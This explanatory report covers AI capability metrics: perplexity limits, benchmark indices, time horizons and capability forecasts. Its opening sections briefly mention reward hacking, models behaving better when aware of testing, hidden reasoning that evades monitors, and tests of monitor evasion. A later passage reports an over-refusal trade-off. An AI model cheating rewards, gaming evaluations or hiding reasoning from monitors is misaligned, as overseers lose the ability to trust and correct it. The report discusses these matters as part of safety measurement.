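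Whether new abilities will appear in that range is much less certain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. 机器之心 reports that METR also found no matching acceleration in the capability index, so the relationship between loss and ability was already changing in 2026.

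OpenAI still has a reasonable case. Loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, does not saturate as ordinary benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. It is also available before reinforcement learning begins, when a developer can still decide to stop. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

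Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own losses. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure whatever reinforcement learning adds. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5, which has an index of 137, but allowed o3, which has an index of 149. A developer could also make the loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. Changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining might be enough. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

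Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's automated audits scored its four latest models for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and it is weak because it covers only four models and because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could improve its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

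OpenAI, by contrast, is worried because models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects monitoring models to improve as well. If hidden reasoning is the main danger, loss may be a better basis for a limit than a capability index, because it tracks the ability to reason without writing it out, which monitors have the most trouble with.

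Much of the dispute depends on how far later training can improve a model whose pretraining has stopped improving. Ivanov estimated this for open-weight models. At a fixed perplexity, the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If frontier laboratories behaved the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress. That slowdown might be worthwhile, but laboratories under a limit would have a strong reason to put more effort into later training, so the past rate may underestimate their progress. Between GPT-4o and o3, released about eleven months apart, OpenAI gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. That gain may be hard to repeat because it came from the first move to reasoning models.

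Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures but warns that tokenizers and data differ between companies. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model down to 0.225, and OpenAI's from about 0.99 down to 0.732, but because of those differences the gap doesn't show whose models are better. The recent acceleration may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of its own code and newer models train on more code. But Ivanov got similar results with web text, code and a mixture of other sources, so the choice of text may matter less than critics fear, at least for open models.

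Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the laboratories would test models before release. Pachocki's limits also allow for other measurements, so the two proposals are more similar than they seem from the argument. A limit based on several measures would catch a model like o3, but developers would first have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict, as loss and the index do for o3 and GPT-4.5.

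## Deciding between one combined index and separate benchmarks

The planners have twelve benchmark scores for each of their fifteen models and want to predict each model's project success rate. They could give every benchmark its own weight in a regression, average the scores into a single index, or combine the index with one or two tests chosen to predict project success. The full regression is the riskiest choice with so few models. Even if none of the twelve benchmarks were related to project success, the regression would on average account for 12/14, or 86%, of the variance in success rates among the fifteen models. A single index unrelated to project success would account for about 7%.

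### What averaging can and cannot do

Part of the error in each score, such as luck in the choice of items, belongs to that benchmark alone. Errors like these partly cancel in an average, so an index is usually more reliable than the tests that go into it. Suppose k benchmarks all correlate at r with the criterion and at c with each other. If their scores are on the same scale, their average correlates with the criterion at

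R = r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

If each benchmark correlates with the criterion at r = 0.60 and with the other benchmarks at c = 0.79, the average among the twelve frontier benchmarks that Zhu studied, an average of two benchmarks correlates with the criterion at 0.63 and an average of twelve at 0.67. Adding more benchmarks like these could not raise the correlation above 0.60/√0.79, or 0.68. If the benchmarks correlated with each other at only 0.50, an average of twelve would reach 0.82, so averaging helps most when the benchmarks are useful predictors that don't overlap much.

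Averaging does not cancel errors that the tests share, such as those caused by leaked answers. An average also can't directly measure a skill that none of its benchmarks test. For example, success on long projects might depend on noticing that a requirement is ambiguous. If none of the twelve benchmarks has ambiguous requirements, adding a hundred similar benchmarks would improve the prediction only to the extent that this skill improves along with the skills they do test.

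Averaging throws information away. A model with 90% on mathematics and 50% on tool use has the same average as one with those scores swapped. With unlimited data, the best prediction from the separate scores would be at least as good as the best prediction from their average. With limited data, the average often predicts better in practice because the analyst has only one weight to estimate.

The loss is worst when benchmarks are negatively correlated. In the subset of 188 open models where MATH and MuSR correlated at −0.64, Sha and Zhao proved that no index with positive weights can correlate above 0.42 with both. Equal weights reach this limit, √((1 − 0.64)/2). The weights also affect which model ranks first. On the full leaderboard of 4,576 models and six benchmarks, random weights changed the winner 38% of the time, and the winner under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

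### Four indices

The first principal component, or PC-1, is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across a set of models:

PC-1 = w₁(x₁ − mean₁) + w₂(x₂ − mean₂) + …

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used principal components as measures of capability and converted them into predictions for new tasks with an S-shaped curve. A PC-1 of zero means average for the sample. Adding new models changes the averages and the weights, so it also changes the scores of the old models.

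Elo ratings come from chess. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows users two anonymous models' answers to their own question and asks which they prefer. If models A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, the chance that a user prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Only differences between Arena Elo ratings are meaningful. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 to winning 91%. Measuring the gap between two evenly matched models to within 10 points takes about 4,600 direct comparisons. Because Arena Elo measures what users prefer, it reflects any taste that most of them share.

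The Epoch Capabilities Index is the public version of a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed to compare models that never took the same tests. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if a small gain in capability takes models from failing most of the benchmark to passing most of it.

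Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. The public index uses larger numbers; *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) lists GPT-5 at 150, Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 142.0.

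METR's time horizon puts capability in units of human working time. METR has people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the steepness, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

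The indices differ in the data they need and in what happens when models improve:

| Index | Data needed | When the tests become too easy |
|---|---|---|
| PC-1 | Every model's score on every benchmark | Saturated tests lose their weight, or add noise if the analyst first gives all tests the same spread |
| Arena Elo | Many votes on pairs of answers | The scale has no maximum, but ratings bunch together if users can't tell good answers apart |
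| Epoch index | At least four benchmarks per model, with enough overlap between models | Harder benchmarks determine the scores, if any exist |
| Time horizon | Tasks with known human times, some long enough for the model to fail | The estimate becomes an extrapolation past the longest tasks |

The Epoch index delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o should score 33% and GPT-5 should score 88%. Later models with capabilities of 4.0 and 4.5 would score 99.8% and 99.9%, although almost a year of progress separates them. The index needs harder benchmarks to tell them apart, but Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks because few models do well on them. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index in arbitrary ways. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly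 doubles its weight.

Time horizons are harder to interpret than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated them from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

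The human times are uncertain too. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, changing how human times were treated moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A forecaster extending the trend can mostly ignore an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number, but it matters to the planners because they care about projects that take an engineer 24 hours. With an error of 2.3 times in either direction, a reported horizon of 24 hours could mean anything from 10 to 55 hours.

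All four measures remain in use. PC-1 is mainly a research method that analysts recompute for each dataset. In September 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch index to measure how far academic papers lag behind the frontier, with Arena Elo as a check. Arena results need some care. A 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, cited by Kearns (2025) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that selective reporting by commercial developers has distorted Arena comparisons. Researchers have also backtested PC-1 and Elo as inputs to forecasts.

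The Epoch index is now a common measure of the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the index have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

METR updated its time-horizon work on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that are much longer and some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none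 of them useful. A time horizon measured on automatically scored tasks may therefore overstate how well a model handles equally long tasks that require judgement.

The Epoch index and the time horizon agree quite well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. The science test GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², even though it tests software skills. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. Horizons and benchmark scores have both risen over time, which inflates all these figures, but the index still predicted the horizon better than a typical single benchmark did.

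### How many dimensions?

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that this was due to a general factor, where a factor is an unobserved variable that accounts for correlations between test scores. If a general factor were the only factor behind language models' benchmark scores, combining the benchmarks into one index would lose almost no information.

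Sha and Zhao summarise the number of dimensions in a set of scores with

effective dimensions = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one principal component's share of the variance. If one component accounts for everything, the result is 1, and if six components have equal shares, it is 6. On the leaderboard with six benchmarks, the largest component had a share of 75.6%. The result was 1.7, so six scores carried less independent information than two unrelated ones would.

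A benchmark that covers many topics doesn't necessarily measure many distinct abilities. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, but its subject scores have only 1.1 effective dimensions. A test of calling software functions has 20 categories but only 1.5 effective dimensions. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, had 29, although only eight or nine of these were distinguishable from chance. Sha and Zhao treat the number of effective dimensions as an upper bound that depends on the models tested.

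In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more demanding check for psychological tests. Tests with the same label should correlate strongly with each other (convergent evidence) and less strongly with tests that have other labels (discriminant evidence). A set of "reasoning" benchmarks could easily pass the first part and fail the second, because strong models tend to do well on all kinds of benchmarks.

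Desai and colleagues applied both checks to 53 models. They kept 48 of the 56 benchmarks they collected, removing those that were saturated or had problems with answer formats. Benchmarks with the same capability label correlated consistently with each other, but correlations between "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks were often as strong as those within each label. Summarisation was the only capability clearly distinct from the others.

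When the team analyzed individual answers, reasoning benchmarks again had no more in common with each other than with knowledge benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, the team predicted which questions each model would answer correctly, once using one ability per model and once using a separate ability per model for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by the chance that a right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this chance by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks.

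By contrast, benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and avoiding bias often correlated weakly or negatively with other safety benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores. A single safety index would hide this trade-off, which developers need to see.

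Some benchmarks were probably put in the wrong category. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The correct answer to many of its questions is "not answerable", and a model can get these wrong because of poor reasoning as well as bias.

The effect of scoring format was especially clear for benchmarks graded by a language model. When two benchmarks were both graded this way, that predicted similar model rankings with a coefficient of 0.526, compared with −0.058 when they tested the same concept. An index made up mostly of benchmarks graded by a language model may partly measure how well a model's style suits the grader.

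These results do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. The models range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing labels. Differences in general ability across this range could hide a smaller difference between two skills. A buyer comparing frontier models of similar strength may care about that smaller difference.

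### Separating model size from capability

Kearns argues that the general factor in language models is largely a proxy for size. Psychologists' methods don't account for size because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. The study uses 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning problems. An ordinary factor analysis found one factor that accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variance. The logarithm of model size explained 47% of the variance in that factor.

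Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model with two changes. Size influences the scores through several capabilities, and the relationship between capability and score is S-shaped instead of linear. In this model the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They seemed to correspond to simple parsing, tasks needing some intuition about language, and multi-step reasoning. Kearns concludes that the general factor is illusory.

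The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped relationship but without size, and its main factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Changing the shape of the relationship therefore split the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference. Directly subtracting the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between subtasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the correlation remains among models of the same size.

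Kearns also ran a test that resembles forecasting the frontier. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted an equation to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single subtask accounts for about 70% of it. Both methods did much better than size alone, so benchmark scores are worth using even when the parameter count is known.

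### One factor that is not quite enough

Commercial developers rarely publish model sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. Zhu took a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, when 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. GDPval compares the quality of professional work, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests agents at a command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test tool use in customer service. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before seeing the data.

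The scores had one dominant dimension. Parallel analysis, a common way to decide how many factors to keep, compares the variance along each dimension of the data with the variance in random data of the same size. The largest dimension had 9.53 times the variance of a single benchmark, above the threshold of 1.79 from random data. The next had 0.91 times, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. To measure how dominant it was, Zhu also extracted three factors, and the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, above the planned threshold of 50%.

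Release date accounted for about half of the variance in that factor. Removing a linear date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. Zhu had required a drop of 15 points and reported the hypothesis as not met. The 0.1-point shortfall means little, because the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

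The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own either. After the adjustment for date, parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks did group together, but a knowledge test and a scientific coding benchmark also belonged strongly to that group, so it is hard to call it an economic factor.

On this evidence, a forecaster might reasonably use a single index. Zhu's remaining test points the other way. It predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, using models left out of the fitting. The average results for the four were:

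| Predictors | Typical error, in standard deviations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Three factors plus other details of the models | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Using three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear for GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking but not for τ²-Bench. The result was almost the same with only one row per model. If success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error would fall from 9.5 points to 8.7.

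The improvement depended on the method. The figures in the last three rows come from ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. Elastic net, another linear method, gave nearly the same gain. Random forests and gradient boosting, which divide the models into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits, predicted all four benchmarks less accurately from three factors than from the average. Their squared errors rose by 0.23 and 0.18, several times the gain from linear methods. Tree methods like these usually need more data than 96 models, and they were less accurate than the linear methods even when predicting from the average, so Zhu is probably right to prefer the linear results.

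An automatically built index can predict surprisingly poorly. The largest factor alone predicted the economic benchmarks with an R² of only 0.11, far below that of the plain average. This is probably because the three factors overlap, and Zhu's scoring method removes most of what they share from each one. A forecaster who wants one number should probably start with an average or a published index.

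### Why both of Zhu's results can be right

An extra dimension can fail parallel analysis and still improve predictions. The second-largest dimension in Zhu's data accounted for 0.91 of the 12 units of variance, or 7.6%. Random data from 96 models could easily produce a dimension that large, so parallel analysis gives no reason to keep it. But if two configurations have the same average and one is relatively better at tool use, that one will probably also do a little better on another tool-use benchmark. The prediction test also compares the two methods' errors on the same configurations, which removes much of the noise and makes a small gain easier to detect.

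Three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the gain wasn't specific to economic benchmarks. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors and may have supplied much of the improvement. Zhu did not run the harder test of predicting all four from the remaining eight. The study shows that one average misses some useful detail in this set of benchmarks. It leaves open whether economic benchmarks add anything that academic ones lack, and whether either kind predicts real professional work.

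### Predicting more than 100 held-out tasks

A more general test of an index is how well it predicts many tasks that were not used to build it. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. They repeatedly fitted their methods to 55 models, gave the other ten a small number of questions, and predicted accuracy on 112 tasks those ten had not yet attempted.

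They compared a single ability per model with a general ability plus three more specific ones. In the multidimensional version, the chance of a correct answer is

σ(α(general ability + weighted specific abilities − difficulty))

with a different α, difficulty and set of weights for each question. During fitting, the method also rewards predictions that use the general ability alone. This keeps the specific abilities from taking over when there is little data.

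After 16 questions, the multidimensional method predicted accuracy on the new tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6. The method used the model's earlier answers to choose the next question that would reduce uncertainty most. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because Krumdick and colleagues checked predictions against 128 held-out questions per task. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, chance alone would cause an average error of about 3.5 points.

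When the questions were fixed in advance, the single ability did about as well as the multidimensional method with up to 32 questions, but worse with more. With 1,024 questions, a separate regression for each new task did better than both. That comparison favours the regression a little, because it is fitted to the training models' results on the task it has to predict.

Choosing questions well also saved money. One difficult table-reading problem costs about 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues weighed how much they would learn from each question against its cost, and reached an error of 7 points with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. Simply choosing the cheapest questions did not work.

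Planners face a harder prediction problem than the one tested here. The 163 tasks come from only 27 datasets, so a task treated as new could be another subject from an exam already included. The researchers also divided the models at random, so a test model could be closely related to some of the 55 used for fitting. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested similar results for them. None of the tasks resembles a software project lasting several days.

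### A decision rule

An index is enough when the criterion is broad, the new model has a typical pattern of strengths, and the prediction errors on held-out models are small enough for the decision. It is also the sensible default when there are few models, because the planners don't have to estimate weights from their own fifteen models. They can use the Epoch index or a plain average and fit one line to predict project success.

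Planners should consider adding a specific test if their projects clearly require something that the index's benchmarks leave out. The index's prediction errors can help them decide what to test. For example, Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their capability predicted. If one developer's models keep doing better on the planners' projects than the index predicts, a test of whatever those models are good at might explain the difference. A specific test is also more useful for choosing between models released in the same month, because their overall scores are likely to be close.

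The best test to add is often not the one with the highest validity coefficient. When an index and a test correlate with the criterion at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at c, together they account for

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁r₂c) / (1 − c²)

Suppose the index has a correlation of 0.72 with project success. Test A, another coding benchmark, has a correlation of 0.65 with success and 0.79 with the index. Test B measures how well a model follows a long specification. Its correlation with success is lower than Test A's, at 0.50, but so is its correlation with the index, at 0.40.

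| Predictors | R² | Reduction in the remaining error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Index alone | 0.52 | – |
| Index and test A | 0.54 | 4% |
| Index and test B | 0.57 | 11% |

Test B adds more because it repeats less of what the index already measures.

The planners also have to estimate a weight for the new test, which makes their predictions noisier. If scores are roughly normal and the planners fit an ordinary regression to n models, adding a second predictor improves forecasts on average only if it removes more than 1/(n − 3) of the remaining error variance. With fifteen models the threshold is 8.3%, so test A would make the forecast worse and test B would barely help. With fifty models it is 2.1%, and both tests would be worth including. Replacing an average with three factors would have to remove twice as much error variance, or about 17% with fifteen models. That is close to the entire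 reduction in squared error that Zhu found, so the planners would gain little from copying the method.

To check whether adding a test to the index improves predictions, the planners should name the test before they look at the project results. If they tried twenty useless tests, unrelated to one another, on fifteen models and kept the best, it would typically seem to remove about 30% of the remaining error variance. After naming the test, they should compare the squared errors with and without it on held-out model families. With only five families, the interval for the difference will be wide. If it includes zero, using the index alone is safer unless there are strong outside reasons to expect the test to help.

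Zhu suggests two similar checks for benchmark builders. The first is whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor once the date trend is removed, and the second is whether several factors predict it better than one average does. A benchmark that passes both probably measures something distinct. If it passes only the second, it has something in common with the existing tests that their average misses. If it passes neither, it mostly measures general progress again. The planners can run these checks on a public leaderboard, which has many more models, before spending 200 hours of review per model to find out whether the new test predicts results on their own projects.

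## Forecasting a frontier score and grading the forecast

The planners have a line that converts an index score into an expected success rate on long projects. Their next model has no index score yet, so they have to forecast that first. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested this kind of two-step forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), then used it to predict scores on three benchmarks for January 2026. That date has passed, so we can compare the predictions with the actual scores.

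### From a date to a score

The first step fits a straight line to an intermediate metric m, such as PC-1 or Arena Elo, against the release date t:

m = a + b × t

The logarithm of the computing used in training can take the place of the date. The second step converts the metric into a benchmark score with an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(m − m₅₀)))

Here m₅₀ is the value of the metric at which models score 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. A new benchmark may have scores for only a year's worth of models, while the metric is available for much older ones. Splitting the forecast in two lets the forecaster estimate the metric's trend from the longer record.

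Suppose k is 0.01 per Elo point, and the forecaster overestimates the next model's Elo by 40 points. The effect depends on where the model is on the curve:

| True score | Forecast score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2% | 4.2 points |
| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 points |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 points |

For small errors in the metric, the error in the score is about

k × p × (1 − p) × error in the metric

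where p is the score. This is largest when p is one half.

Errors in dates follow the opposite pattern and grow as scores approach the ceiling. If Elo rises by 100 points a year, going from 50% to 53% takes about six weeks on this curve, but going from 87% to 90% takes about three and a half months. A forecast near the ceiling can therefore be within a few points of the right score and still be months off on the date.

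The curve adds its own error, because models with the same Elo don't all get the same benchmark score. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine as

total error = √(error from the trend² + error from the curve²)

### Backtesting on 38 models

A backtest forecasts known results using only data that predates them. Pimpale and colleagues ran one on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and its six benchmarks. They used an expanding window, fitting the method on the earliest models, predicting the scores of later ones, adding those models to the data and repeating. A random split would make the test too easy because the method would be fitted partly on models released after the one it predicts.

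They first compared how well each quantity predicts benchmark scores when its value is known:

| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

A perfect score is 1, so an error of 0.068 is 6.8 percentage points. PC-1 has some built-in advantage here because it is calculated from the same kind of benchmark scores that it predicts.

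A real forecast has to predict the metric too. The errors of the full forecasts were:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Release date to PC-1 to benchmark | 0.082 |
| Release date to Elo to benchmark | 0.095 |
| Release date to benchmark | 0.125 |
| Training compute to Elo to benchmark | 0.197 |

The error for release date alone differs between the two tables, so their figures are only roughly comparable. We can use the formula above to roughly estimate the error the first step added. It is √(0.095² − 0.080²), or about 5 points, for release date and Elo, and √(0.197² − 0.080²), or about 18 points, for training compute and Elo.

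Arena Elo and training compute each predict benchmark scores fairly well. But predicting Elo from compute, and then scores from Elo, gave about twice the error of predicting scores directly from compute, probably because compute predicts Elo poorly. Developers can raise a model's Elo with little extra compute by training it to write answers that people like. An intermediate metric therefore helps only if the forecaster can predict it well.

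These errors come from few frontier models. If 38 models had appeared in random order of quality, only about four would have been the best so far when they were released. Models improve over time, so the real number is higher, but it is still well short of 38. The six benchmarks don't provide six times as much evidence, because the same models were tested on all of them. If the 0.095 came from ten independent frontier results, its standard error would be about 0.02, which is more than the gap between Elo and PC-1. The poor result for compute through Elo is harder to explain by chance.

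For their published forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, although PC-1 had done slightly better than Elo. Arena's Elo ratings include the closed commercial models that usually hold the records, whereas the Open LLM Leaderboard covers only open models.

### Averages are easier to predict than single tests

David Owen had already measured the accuracy of such extrapolation in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), using eleven model architectures whose training compute ranged over five orders of magnitude. Owen fitted curves to the smaller models' scores and predicted the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The predictions missed the average BIG-Bench Hard score by 6 percentage points on average. They missed scores on individual BIG-Bench tasks by an average of 18 points, which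 was still clearly better than guessing.

Averaging explains much of the difference. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks, and if errors of 18 points on each were unrelated, the error of the average would be about 18/√23, or 4 points. The actual error was 6 points, which suggests that the errors are partly shared, as they would be if scores on all the tasks rose faster than expected.

Ho and colleagues, citing Owen, also write that forecasts are especially poor before models reach the steep part of the curve. When every model scores between 0% and 5%, many different S-curves fit the data about equally well but show scores rising sharply at different points.

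The benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues chose for 2026 are closer to Owen's single tasks than to the average across tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains only repairs to Python projects. Cybench contains problems from hacking competitions, in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering, has only seven tasks. We should probably expect errors closer to 18 points than to 6.

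### The forecasts for January 2026

For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, there are separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Low elicitation means a general-purpose agent without much tuning for the benchmark, and high elicitation means the best agent anyone has built. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the records at the start and end of the period, along with the median forecasts of 421 people in a survey run by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to the public:

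| Benchmark | Record at end of 2024 | Two-step forecast | Survey median | Record at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 54% low, 87% high | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% low, 66% high | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about 6 points too high. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at 80.9%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that score as an average over five trials with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering) switched off. With extended thinking on, the model scored 80.6%.

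The high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was 66%, which was 16 points too low. Claude Opus 4.5 also held the record on this benchmark, with an average success rate of 82% on single attempts. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 challenges and gave the model a code editor, a terminal and standard security-testing tools. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored 60% on the same tasks, so a forecaster who checked the forecast against that model would have thought it was about right.

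The worst forecast was for RE-Bench, where a score of 0 means no improvement on the agent's starting code and 1 matches a human expert's reference solution. The forecast was 0.73, but the survey question resolved at 1.13, based on Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model attempted five of the seven tasks, since the other two need internet access. It had sixteen two-hour attempts at each, and on most tasks only the best attempt counted.

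Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives a lower average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, which is still 0.31 above the forecast. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 1.27 in Deep Think mode. Google DeepMind still judged that neither model could automate its researchers' work, so an expert-level score on RE-Bench is a fairly narrow achievement.

The backtest gives a rough idea of how wide the forecasts' intervals should have been. If errors of 9.5 points were typical and roughly normal, a 95% interval would extend about 19 points each way, giving 68% to 100% for SWE-bench Verified and 47% to 85% for Cybench. Both intervals contain the actual result, though the Cybench interval only barely does. Results can easily fall within intervals that wide, and the intervals would have been of little use to someone who needed to know whether a model would score above 75%.

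### When scores reached 90% or expert level

The forecasts also imply dates for reaching a score of 90%. If the metric rises steadily, the S-curve makes the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), also rise steadily. We can therefore draw a straight line in log-odds from the record at the end of 2024 to the forecast for January 2026, and extend it to 90%. The dates are approximate because the records and the forecasts did not come from identical agents.

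For SWE-bench Verified, the line crosses 90% in May 2026. If the line starts from 55%, the record before OpenAI announced o3 in late December 2024, it crosses in March. The first score above 90% seems to be the 93.9% that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, between the two dates. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports this score, and notes on the system card published as *SWE-bench* add that the model ran at maximum effort and that the figure is again an average over five trials. Anthropic did not release the model for general use, so a question about publicly available models would have resolved later.

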